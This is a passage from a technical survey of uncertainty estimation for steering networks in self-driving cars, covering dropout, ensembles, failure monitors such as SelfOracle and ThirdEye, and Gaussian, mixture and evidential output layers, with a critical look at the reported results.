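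In unfamiliar conditions, the system raised the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90 (±0.05). The accompanying plots are for the VI network. A car that braked at every opportunity would also avoid the obstacle, so the researchers repeated the test in the environment from the training data, where the car drove safely every time and never asked the operator to take over. This rules out constant braking, but it doesn't show how often the system would stop unnecessarily on an unfamiliar road without an obstacle, where a detector of unfamiliarity is most likely to raise false alarms.

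The researchers also set the thresholds using the same kind of scenario. They first let the car drive without warnings and observed how uncertainty behaved as it approached the obstacle. Doing this in closed loop made sense, because recordings of another driver may not include the images that the controller's own mistakes lead to. But the 0.90 applies to a warning system tuned for a parked vehicle on a straight road, and the thresholds may not suit a junction or a pedestrian.

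The roundabout experiment measured how safely each network drove without any warning system. The car started about ten metres before the entrance and had to take the first exit without leaving a marked corridor. Across all weather conditions, HMC reached a safety of 0.766 and VI 0.91. Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it scored 0.87 across dry conditions and 0.58 once rain was included. That drop would be consistent with a third of all drives taking place in rain and all of those failing.

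HMC did worse than VI, even though it approximates the posterior with the fewest assumptions. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to HMC's wide variance, which can help in a warning system but made more of the drives leave the corridor. The roundabout drives had no alarms, so they don't show whether dropout's uncertainty rose early enough in the rain to stop the car.

### Whole feature maps and sensor noise

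Two other studies used dropout to predict steering from recordings of real cars. In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018) collected more than seven hours of driving in a converted Toyota Prius. They used spatial dropout, which switches off whole feature maps in a convolutional layer rather than single values. Each map shows where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Neighbouring values in a map are strongly correlated, so switching off single values removes little information.

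The network learned faster with spatial dropout than with ordinary dropout, and its mean uncertainty error (prediction error divided by predictive variance) was lower, at 1.74 compared with 2.67. This ratio penalises large errors made with low variance. But it also falls whenever the variance grows, even needlessly, so a low ratio alone does not show that the variance is calibrated or that it can flag errors. Amini and colleagues found that the variance rose in tighter turns, which were rarer in the data, and they interpret this as dropout responding to a lack of data. The larger steering values in those turns could also explain some of the increase.

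Standard dropout variance leaves out noise in the camera, apart from the constant $1/\tau$. Loquercio and colleagues add it by sending the noise through the network along with the image. Each pixel becomes a normal distribution whose mean is the recorded brightness and whose variance comes from the known properties of the sensor. Every layer then calculates the mean and variance of its output from those of its input, a method called assumed density filtering. Pass $t$ ends with a steering value $\mu_t$ and a variance $v_t$ due to sensor noise, and the total over all the dropout passes is

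$$\sigma^2_{\text{tot}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[v_t+(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2\Bigr] .$$

This is the law of total variance, with sensor noise as the aleatoric part. The noise also affects the values $\mu_t$, so a noisy image can increase their spread across passes.

The method works on a network that is already trained, even one trained without dropout. Loquercio and colleagues try 20 dropout rates afterwards and keep the one that gives the recorded angles the highest likelihood. On Udacity's dataset of real road images, with 20 passes for each method that needs sampling, they obtained these results, where lower is better in both columns:

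| Method | Root-mean-square error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Sensor noise only | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Learned variance with dropout | 0.11 | −1.1 |
| Sensor noise with dropout | 0.09 | −1.0 |

Adding sensor noise improved the densities without reducing accuracy. The network that learned its own variance had slightly better densities still, but its predictions were less accurate. The likelihood combines calibration and sharpness, so the table doesn't show whether any of the methods identifies the worst steering errors. The aleatoric part also captures less uncertainty than its name suggests. A clear image of an obstacle that the car can pass on either side contains little sensor noise, so $v_t$ would be small even though the steering angle is highly uncertain.

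Loquercio and colleagues tested a threshold in closed loop on a simulated drone, not a car. A small network corrected the drone's flight model, and the controller discarded the correction whenever its uncertainty exceeded five times the average. This reduced the tracking error by 2% on a circular path and by 8% on a figure-of-eight. Running 20 passes per prediction allowed about ten steering predictions a second, a third of PilotNet's frame rate.

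### Dropout in driving tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tested dropout on larger driving systems, and the results depend on what the uncertainty is supposed to predict.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, used dropout variance to judge whole models. A model's average error on recorded drives is a poor guide to how well it drives in closed loop, partly because recordings are mostly uneventful. The paper therefore multiplies the error in each frame by a power of its dropout variance, which gives uncertain frames more weight. In CARLA, the weighted error correlated with closed-loop performance over 13% better than earlier measures did, which suggests that errors in uncertain frames matter more for driving. However, the measure also combines several kinds of error with optimised weights, so the improvement may not be due to dropout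 alone. It also needs the recorded human action for every frame, which is not available to a car on the road.

Dropout did much worse as a collision alarm. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to UniAD, a network that plans a short trajectory from camera images, on the real-world dataset nuScenes. They used dropout only in the planning part and took the spread of the trajectories' end points as the warning signal. A plan counted as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user, which happened in 8.1% of cases. The AUROC was 0.64, the same as for the regression network in the 2018 Oxford study. At the threshold that caught half the collisions, only 13% of alarms were correct. A simple check for overlap between the plan and the predicted paths of other road users reached an AUROC of 0.79,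 and an ensemble reached 0.82.

Part of the explanation may be that dropout variance measures uncertainty about the planned path, while a collision also depends on where other cars go. The variance can be low because all the thinned networks predict similar paths, even if those paths cross another car's.

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. Their network receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, and it learns by driving among copies of itself in simulation. They measure uncertainty by running the network five times with dropout and adding the disagreement about which action to take to the disagreement about how good the situation is. They sorted about 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The share of drives that ended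 in a collision, left the road or did not finish was 1.01% in the least uncertain group and 14.96% in the most uncertain group.

Uncertainty ranks the drives well by risk of failure, but an alarm that flagged the most uncertain tenth would be wrong in 85% of the drives it flagged. The failure rates in the paper's main results add up to about 3.6%, so that tenth would contain roughly two fifths of all failures. The analysis compares whole drives, so it doesn't establish how long before a failure the uncertainty rises.

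Marvi and colleagues converted the raw uncertainty into a probability of failure by fitting a logistic curve on separate training scenarios. The predicted and observed failure rates then differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The fit did not change the ranking. Adding dropout to an otherwise standard network made the driving worse, lowering the share of drives that reached their goal without a collision from 99.29% to 98.50%. The share recovered, to 99.41%, only when the researchers also rewarded half of the simulated cars during training for making their neighbours uncertain.

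## Ensembles as predictors of off-road failures

A deep ensemble trains several networks separately on the same task and treats their disagreement as uncertainty, whereas dropout gets its spread of steering angles from one trained network. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks, with five networks as the default. In the Udacity simulator, ensembles later predicted most of the times a car left the road. They also raised fewer false alarms than dropout, though it is much harder to establish how few.

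### Why separately trained networks disagree

The networks in an ensemble usually share their architecture and training data but differ in their random initial weights and the order in which they see the examples. Many different weight settings fit the data about equally well, so each network ends training with a different one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every network on the full dataset. Their results were worse when they gave each network its own random resample, a common practice with other kinds of ensemble. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

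A toy model shows how the disagreement arises. Suppose a network estimates a steering angle $a$ from the lane markings in an image and an angle $b$ from the edge of the road, then outputs $w_1a+w_2b$. On sunny roads $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit the data perfectly. Suppose three networks learn the weights (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). In a sunny 4° bend they all predict 4°. If snow hides the lane markings, so that $a=0$, they predict 0°, 2° and 4°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°. If snow also hides the edge of the road, so that $b=0$ too, all three predict 0°, and the standard deviation is zero even though every prediction is wrong by 4°.

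Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observed both effects in image classification. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. The ensemble's uncertainty about the letters rose with the number of networks, while dropout still gave confident predictions for some letters. But the ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

In an ensemble for regression, each network can output a mean and a variance, and the law of total variance combines the networks' variances with the spread between their means. A common shortcut is to train the networks on squared error and use only the variance between their predictions. This leaves out the noise in the observations, so the predictive densities are usually far too narrow. In a test on predicting the release years of songs, the 80% intervals from five such networks contained only 20% of the true values.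 If the errors were Gaussian, the standard deviations would have been about five times too small. Adding networks does not fix the problem. On Boston house prices, going from five networks to ten improved the logarithmic score from 17.3 to 10.6, but five networks with learned variances reached 2.4.

The main driving experiment with ensembles used this shortcut, so its densities are unlikely to be calibrated. For the alarm to work, disagreement among the ensemble's members only has to rise before a failure.

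### 265 failures on a simulated track

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested ensembles and dropout on DAVE-2, another name for NVIDIA's PilotNet. A failure meant that the simulated car left the track. The 265 failures came from three benchmarks:

- **Extreme weather.** 21 one-lap drives with rain, snow, fog or a day-and-night cycle, some of them combined, all with strong changes in lighting.
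- **Moderate weather.** 30 one-lap drives with rain, fog or snow at ten intensities, without the changes in lighting.
- **Mutants.** Drives in sunshine by deliberately faulty networks, for example ones trained on wrongly labelled data or with a poor learning rate.

The researchers looked for an alarm one, two or three seconds before each failure. At its constant speed of 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 13, 27 and 40 metres in those times. Earlier work in the same simulator found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at this speed.

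The drives came from an existing dataset, but Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles on about 32,000 images from sunny laps. They kept only networks that could drive several laps without leaving the track. The ensembles therefore appear to have scored recorded images from drives in which another network was steering. This matters most for the mutants, because the healthy networks in an ensemble don't share the mutant's fault. Their disagreement can rise only because of changes in the camera images, for example when the car is already drifting towards the verge. That would still be a useful warning, but it doesn't measure the faulty network's own uncertainty.

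### From disagreement to an alarm

The alarm rule builds on SelfOracle, a failure predictor that Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested in the same simulator. Grewal and colleagues applied it in four steps:

1. For each frame, compute the variance of the networks' steering angles.
2. Divide the drive into one-second windows that do not overlap, and keep the highest score in each.
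3. Fit a Gamma distribution to the window scores from normal driving in sunshine.
4. Set the threshold at a chosen quantile of this distribution, and raise an alarm whenever a window exceeds it.

Taking the maximum makes the rule sensitive to a single uncertain frame. The Gamma distribution suits scores that are always positive and have a long right tail. Its density is

$$f(s)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,s^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta s},\qquad s>0,$$

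where $\alpha$ determines the shape and $\beta$ the scale. For one set of SelfOracle scores, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues estimated $\alpha=15$ and $\beta=392$. The mean score is then 15/392 = 0.038. The 0.95 quantile is 0.056, the 0.99 quantile 0.065 and the 0.999 quantile 0.076, so even the strictest of these thresholds is only twice the mean.

The quantile sets the expected rate of false alarms in normal driving. At 0.95, one window in 20 exceeds the threshold, so with one-second windows there is a false alarm every 20 seconds. At 0.99 there is one every 100 seconds, and at 0.999 one every 1,000 seconds, or three to four an hour.

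These rates hold only if the fitted curve is accurate far into its tail. One lap in the simulator provides fewer than a thousand windows, so on average less than one lies beyond the 0.999 quantile. The threshold therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and hardly at all on observed extremes. SelfOracle's best version, for example, had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in normal driving when the threshold was set for 5%, but only 0.2% when it was set for 1%. A threshold that is too high in this way reduces false alarms but misses more failures.

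The ensembles underestimate the variances, but this does not necessarily make the alarm less accurate. If all the variances are too small by the same factor, the fitted threshold is smaller by that factor too, so the alarm flags the same cases.

### SelfOracle and ThirdEye

Grewal and colleagues compared their methods with two existing failure predictors. One of them, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, in this version to only two numbers, and then reconstructs it. After training on sunny images, the autoencoder reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. SelfOracle therefore detects distribution shift, but it uses no information from the driving network, so it can miss a failure on a familiar road if the fault lies in that network.

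Stocco, Weiss and colleagues first evaluated SelfOracle on three steering networks and three tracks. They required an alarm more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road, and also counted false alarms during safe stretches in bad weather. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the best version predicted 77% of the failures, but it also flagged 12% of the safe windows on the altered tracks, and only 28% of its alarms were correct. The introduction to their paper reports the 77% alongside a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that threshold. At the stricter threshold, which keeps false alarms in normal driving below 1%, SelfOracle predicted 56% of the failures.

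ThirdEye (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) examines the driving network itself. For every frame, it computes an attention map, which shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. To reduce noise, it averages the maps of 20 slightly altered copies of the image. In normal driving, attention concentrates on the edges of the lane, and before a failure it often spreads into the background. The version that Grewal and colleagues used scores the average change between consecutive maps, on the theory that attention that shifts a lot between frames is a sign of uncertainty. As printed, the formula adds up signed differences, so a shift of attention from the lane to the trees would score zero if the map's total brightness stayed the same.

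### Ensembles against dropout and the two baselines

To combine missed failures and false alarms in one number, Grewal and colleagues use the F3 score. With precision $P$ and recall $R$ it is

$$F_3=\frac{10\,PR}{9P+R},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{F_3}=\frac{0.1}{P}+\frac{0.9}{R} .$$

The F3 score gives recall nine times the weight of precision because a missed failure is more dangerous than an unnecessary warning. A predictor with 42% precision and 100% recall has an F3 of 88%, while one with 100% precision and 42% recall has only 45%. The score therefore penalizes false alarms very lightly. If a quarter of all windows preceded a failure, a predictor that flagged every window would reach 77%.

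The averages over all three benchmarks and all three warning times, in per cent, were as follows:

| Method | Threshold quantile | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.999 | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.999 | 79 | 96 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.999 | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 0.99 | 37 | 92 | 76 |
| Dropout, 64 passes | 0.99 | 36 | 89 | 73 |
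| Dropout, 128 passes | 0.99 | 36 | 88 | 74 |
| SelfOracle | 0.99 | 60 | 79 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 0.95 | 24 | 88 | 66 |

Dropout caught almost as many failures as the ensembles. Most of the difference in F3 comes from dropout's false alarms, and quadrupling the number of passes did not reduce them. The thresholds differ because Grewal and colleagues used the best one for each method. ThirdEye's low precision was therefore measured at a threshold where one false alarm is expected every 20 seconds, compared with one every 17 minutes for the ensembles.

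The researchers used the same failures to choose the best configurations and to report the results. They chose from 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, 30 ensembles and five thresholds. This favours every method somewhat, and those with many settings the most. Testing the chosen configurations on a separate set of drives would have removed this advantage.

An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, and one of 50 took 17.7. Both fit within the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. Dropout with 32 passes took 13.6 milliseconds, and SelfOracle took 12.8. ThirdEye was the slowest, taking about 105 times as long as the ensembles. A single pass takes between 0.35 and 0.5 milliseconds in both ensembles and dropout, so small ensembles are faster because they need fewer passes. However, a five-network ensemble requires five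 training runs instead of one. Memory is not an obstacle for a network this small, since 50 copies needed only 1.37 gigabytes.

Such rankings can depend on the details of the evaluation. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues reported an average F3 of 85 for ThirdEye and 57 for SelfOracle. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues found the reverse order on the same three benchmarks, with 66 for ThirdEye and 75 for SelfOracle. They had adjusted the windows to each drive's actual frame rate, where the earlier study used a fixed 15 frames, and allowed SelfOracle a stricter threshold. One of the 2022 scores also looks doubtful. For SelfOracle in extreme weather, the study lists a precision of 23% and a recall of 87%, which give an F3 of 68, but it lists the F3 as 33. Averaging over separate drives might explain part of this gap. With an F3 of 68 for extreme weather, SelfOracle's overall average in 2022 would have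 been about 69.

The ensembles' lead over dropout is large enough that changes of this kind may not overturn it, but their lead over SelfOracle is less consistent. In extreme weather, SelfOracle averaged 92 and ensembles of five and ten networks averaged 87, contrary to the paper's conclusion that ensembles were better under all conditions. SelfOracle's autoencoder does well where the image itself changes most, but its score falls to 57 on the mutants, which drive in ordinary sunshine.

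### Were there really no false alarms?

In their abstract, Grewal and colleagues write that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with a relatively small number of networks. The detailed results support this only for some conditions. Each cell gives precision and recall in per cent:

| Benchmark and warning time | 5 networks | 10 networks | 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
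| Extreme weather, 1 second | 42 / 100 | 42 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Extreme weather, 3 seconds | 43 / 100 | 43 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Moderate weather, 1 second | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Moderate weather, 3 seconds | 72 / 70 | 89 / 79 | 72 / 70 |
| Mutants, 1 second | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mutants, 3 seconds | 100 / 81 | 100 / 87 | 94 / 81 |

At 42% precision, there are 1.4 false alarms for every correct one. In extreme weather, only the ensemble of 50 networks avoided false alarms. In moderate weather, ensembles of 5 and 50 networks both missed 30% of the failures when predicting three seconds ahead, so the larger ensemble had no advantage at the warning time that would leave the most time to react.

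It is also unclear which drives the false alarms come from. Grewal and colleagues describe their method as counting false alarms in normal driving, of which there was one lap per benchmark, but their results section says they measured precision in anomalous conditions. One would expect less than one false alarm in a normal lap at the 0.999 threshold, which is hard to reconcile with 1.4 per detected failure unless the Gamma curve fits very badly. The number of false alarms in a normal lap also shouldn't depend on how long before a failure one looks, as long as the windows and the threshold stay the same. Yet precision in moderate weather falls from 100% at one second to 72% at three seconds for the ensembles of 5 and 50. That could happen if the researchers scored drives without any alarm as zero precision before averaging, or if they did count alarms in the bad-weather drives.

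If the false alarms do come from normal laps, the same laps seem to have set the threshold, so the threshold is partly being tested on the data used to set it. The sample is also tiny. Even ten minutes (600 windows) of new driving without a false alarm would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of 0.5% per window, or one false alarm every 200 seconds, since $(1-0.005)^{600}\approx0.05$. This estimate generously assumes that neighbouring windows are independent.

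Counting false alarms only in sunshine also means that a detector could get a perfect score just by sounding continuously whenever it snowed. It would reach 100% precision and 100% recall in the snow without distinguishing the seconds before the car leaves the road from the minutes in which it drives safely through the same weather. The 50 networks may have achieved their perfect result in extreme weather this way. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues avoided the problem by including safe windows from the altered tracks, and on those tracks most of SelfOracle's alarms turned out to be false.

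The mutants provide better evidence, because the weather in those drives matches the training data. An ensemble of five networks predicted 81% of the failures three seconds ahead, with a reported precision of 100%. But a car that has been drifting for three seconds produces unusual images, and simply measuring its distance from the centre of the lane might predict the failure just as early. Grewal and colleagues did not make this comparison.

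### Large steering errors and failures of the drive

None of these results shows whether disagreement is higher in frames with a large steering error. The alarm is meant to predict when the car will leave the road, which is the outcome of a series of steering predictions. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues argue that this is the right target because nobody knows the optimal steering angle in a new scene, and even if someone did, it would be hard to say in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. They therefore define misbehaviour by what happens to the whole vehicle.

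*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) takes the opposite approach. A second network learns to predict PilotNet's steering error from saliency maps, which resemble ThirdEye's attention maps, and any error above 5° counts as unsafe. The network detected failures better from these maps than from the camera images. The 5° limit makes frames easy to label, but it doesn't account for what the car does next.

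A rough calculation shows how far the two targets can diverge. At speed $v$, with wheelbase $L$, a constant error $\delta$ in the angle of the front wheels moves a car sideways by approximately

$$y\approx\frac{v^2\tan\delta}{2L}\,t^2$$

within a time $t$. Take 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and ten frames a second. A network that errs by 6° to the left in one frame and 6° to the right in the next displaces the car by only 7 centimetres, although both frames exceed a 5° limit. A steady error of 1° never comes near the limit, but after two seconds the car is 2.3 metres off course, which is enough to leave most lanes.

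In closed loop, the network normally detects that the car is off centre and steers back, so a steady error of this kind persists only if the correction also fails. Average error on recorded drives doesn't measure how errors accumulate or whether the network corrects them. In the ThirdEye paper, Stocco and colleagues call offline tests of the network alone "not useful" for exposing the failures that occur when the car drives. That is too strong as a general rule, because Aich and colleagues found that recorded errors correlated more closely with closed-loop performance in CARLA once they were weighted by uncertainty. But results on predicting large steering errors do not carry over to predicting off-road failures, or the reverse. An uncertainty measure could rank steering errors well and still warn too late of a slow drift, or it could predict departures from the road while missing large errors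 that cancel out.

### Ensembles and monitors in later simulations

*Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ahmed, Roza and Mata, 2025) used the CARLA simulator to train a network to forecast how far a car will deviate from its lane, based on sequences of sensor and control data. Lane deviation accumulates as real driving errors do, and unlike a departure from the road, it has a value at every moment. The study compared 24 variants, with and without ensembles and with and without correcting the uncertainty after training. The corrected versions reached an expected normalized calibration error below 0.03, so their predicted standard deviations differed from the actual errors by less than 3% on average. Uncorrected versions predicted narrower distributions but made overconfident errors. Ensembles made the forecasts more robust but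 required considerable extra computation. The low calibration error does not measure what share of dangerous deviations an alarm would catch.

Grewal and colleagues scored drives in which alarms could not change the outcome, and they left automatic responses in the simulator and tests on physical vehicles to future work. Xiong and colleagues tested automatic responses for networks that plan whole trajectories, letting their collision monitors trigger the brakes in closed-loop simulation. Such a test also shows how much false alarms impair driving, since each one slows the car. *Centaur* (2025) reports this effect for another trajectory planner. Its best uncertainty measure identified 62.8% of the planner's failures, but switching to a cautious fallback trajectory at each alarm lowered the overall driving score, and the measures that caught more failures lowered it further.

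## Networks that output their own spread: Gaussian, mixture and evidential layers

A single network with extra outputs for the width or shape of the predictive density can estimate the spread of steering angles in one pass per image, whereas dropout and ensembles need several. A Gaussian layer adds a variance, a mixture density network can represent several peaks, and an evidential layer is meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. All three learn from recorded angles alone, because nobody can label an image with its correct uncertainty.

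### The Gaussian output layer

David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed a network that outputs both a mean and a variance in 1994, and Kendall and Gal applied the idea to images in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. For frame $i$ the network outputs a mean angle $\mu_i$ and the logarithm of the variance, $s_i=\log\sigma_i^2$. The loss is

$$L_i=\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\frac12\log\sigma_i^2=\frac12e^{-s_i}(y_i-\mu_i)^2+\frac12 s_i ,$$

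which is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution without its constant. With a fixed $\sigma$ it reduces to squared error. Kendall and Gal use the logarithm because $e^{s_i}$ is always positive and the loss then involves no division by zero.

A larger variance shrinks the first term and raises the second. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 1° and its angle is wrong by 5°, the loss is 12.5. It would be 2.1 with a standard deviation of 5° and 2.4 with 10°. For a single frame, the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error.

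The derivative shows how hard each frame pushes:

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}=\frac12\left(1-\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

At a standard deviation of 1°, the derivative is −12 for an error of 5° and +0.375 for an error of 0.5°. Training moves $s_i$ in the opposite direction, so the 5° error pushes the variance up 32 times as hard as the 0.5° error pushes it down. Over many similar images, the variance settles at their mean squared error. If 99 of them have an error of 0.5° and one has an error of 5°, the standard deviation ends up at 0.71° instead of 0.5°. All images share the network's weights, so the increase carries over to other images that look similar. A network can therefore learn to predict wider densities in bends than on straight roads, and so to rank frames by their likely error.

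For an unfamiliar image, the network extrapolates the variance as well as the angle, so the variance may be too small. Kendall and Gal state that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples from outside the training data, so they combine the Gaussian layer with dropout. The variances can also be too small on familiar roads, because the network learns them from its errors on training images, which are usually smaller than its errors on new ones.

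### When the network widens the density instead of improving the mean

Frames with a high predicted variance have little influence on the predicted angle during training, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that angle, $\mu_i$, is $(\mu_i-y_i)/\sigma_i^2$. Kendall and Gal present this as an advantage, since it limits the damage from wrongly labelled images. But the network can also predict a high variance for images that are correctly labelled but difficult, and then it hardly learns from them.

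*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the fault on a simple sine curve with very little noise. A network trained on squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the fit was still poor after ten million updates, and changing the optimiser, the architecture or the settings did not fix it.

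Training first produces roughly the best straight line through the curve, with a variance that matches the remaining errors. Errors above and below the line cancel, so little pushes the line to bend. Once the network starts to fit one part of the curve, the variance there shrinks and that part gains even more influence, which Seitzer and colleagues call a "rich get richer" effect. Suppose two frames have errors of 0.5° and 5°, and each frame's predicted standard deviation matches its error. Under squared error, the 5° frame pulls on the mean ten times as hard as the 0.5° frame. Under the Gaussian loss, the pull is the error divided by the variance, which gives 5/25 = 0.2 for the 5° frame and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for the 0.5° frame, so the ratio is reversed. In the sine example, training proceeded as if points from the badly fitted region were drawn about a hundred times less often than under uniform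 sampling.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each frame's loss by $\sigma_i^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing derivatives. The pull on the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu_i-y_i}{\sigma_i^{\,2-2\beta}} .$$

With β = 0 this is the ordinary Gaussian loss, and with β = 1 the mean is trained as it would be under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, at which the gradient for the mean has size 1 in both example frames.

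The remedy worked well in two tests that required the network to predict how an object would move next, one with a sliding object and one with a robot arm. It worked less well for estimating the distance of each pixel in photographs of rooms. Each cell gives the root-mean-square error (lower is better) and the log-likelihood (higher is better):

| Training loss | Sliding object | Robot arm | Depth in photographs |
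|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0192 / 8.0 | 0.00163 / 18.7 | 0.385 / −4.5 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 / 9.3 | 0.00096 / 24.7 | 0.379 / −7.5 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 / – | 0.00103 / – | 0.378 / – |

On the photographs, the closest of these tasks to steering from a camera, the remedy slightly improved the predictions but made the densities worse. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, raised the log-likelihood to 11.3 for the sliding object and 30.4 for the robot arm, but the predictions were less accurate than those of β-NLL.

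The fault may also affect steering networks. When Loquercio and colleagues tested such networks on Udacity's road images, the one with a learned variance had the best likelihood but the largest errors. We would expect the fault to produce this pattern, although they did not look for it as a cause.

Seitzer and colleagues found that the sliding-object points the Gaussian network had ignored were the most important ones, where objects interacted physically. In driving, the equivalent might be sharp bends. A network that never learned to steer through them would have its largest errors and its widest densities in the same frames. Its poor steering could then give its uncertainty a high AUROC, so a comparison of alarms needs to report prediction errors alongside the detection results. The example also casts doubt on the label "aleatoric", since the variance in those bends would come from poor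 training and not from noise in the data.

### Two peaks at a fork

A Gaussian layer still has only one peak. Bishop's mixture density network of 1994 outputs the weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and standard deviations $\sigma_k$ of several Gaussian components:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\bigl(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k(x)^2\bigr),\qquad \sum_k\pi_k(x)=1 .$$

With two components, the network has six outputs instead of one, and the rest of it can stay the same. Training minimises $-\log p(y\mid x)$.

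Suppose that 30% of drivers take the left branch at a fork, steering to about −8°, and 70% take the right branch, steering to about 6°. Each group has a standard deviation of 1°. A well-trained mixture has a peak for each branch, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The best single Gaussian has a mean of 1.8° and a standard deviation of 6.5°, so its most likely angle points between the branches. In the mixture, the density at 6° is about 6,800 times the density at 1.8°. For a driver who steers to exactly 6°, the logarithmic score is 1.3 for the mixture and 3.0 for the single Gaussian.

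The peaks stay apart during training because each recorded angle mainly affects the component that explains it. Component $k$ receives the share

$$r_k=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}$$

of the pull. For a driver who steers to 5°, the share of the left component is practically zero, so the frame adjusts the right peak and leaves the left one where it is.

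When the predicted density has two peaks, the controller has to pick one, for instance the one with the larger weight, because the mean is again 1.8°, between the two. If the weights are close to one half, small changes in the image may reverse the choice from frame to frame, and the car would then roughly follow the average of the two branches. The controller therefore needs to remember its previous choice or be given a route.

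Error detection also becomes harder. The variance of the mixture at the fork is 42.2, of which 41.2 comes from the distance between the peaks. An alarm based on total variance would go off at every fork, even where the network has learned both branches perfectly. An alarm based only on the width of the chosen peak would not go off, because that width is only 1°, but it would also miss a strong second peak that might be the correct one. Decision confidence, which Michelmore and colleagues used in CARLA, has the same difficulty, because it is at most about 0.7 at this fork.

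In a New York University thesis, Zhang applied a related model to differences between drivers. Drivers with different preferences react differently to the same scene, and a network trained to minimise its distance from all their reactions may, for example, hit the vehicle ahead. Zhang's variational mixture density network adds a discrete hidden variable to represent the different reactions, and in experiments it reproduced both the expert behaviour and its variability.

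Hoffmann and Klein consider mixture density networks easy to train, and the only drawback they name is that the densities are often not calibrated. This may be because the likelihood has no upper limit. A component can keep increasing the likelihood by narrowing around a single recorded angle, so it is sensible to set a minimum width for each component.

*Calibrating Uncertainty Models for Steering Angle Estimation* (Hubschneider, Hutmacher and Zöllner, 2019) addressed calibration for steering models. Driving performance needs a separate test, because neither calibration nor good driving guarantees the other. At the fork, a perfectly calibrated mixture would still drive badly if the controller steered to its mean. The dropout networks of Michelmore and colleagues could drive, even though the regression version's densities were far too wide. Neither calibration nor driving performance measures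 how well a model's uncertainty detects errors.

### Four outputs for two kinds of uncertainty

Gaussian and mixture layers have no output for epistemic uncertainty. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed to add one without dropout or an ensemble. They assume that each recorded angle comes from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are both unknown. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe how likely different means and variances are:

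$$\mu\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\gamma,\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \nu>0,\ \alpha>1,\ \beta>0 .$$

This is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice in Bayesian statistics for a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance. (The β here has nothing to do with β-NLL.) One can read $\nu$ as the number of imaginary measurements that support the mean, and $2\alpha$ as the number that support the variance. The prediction and the two uncertainties follow directly:

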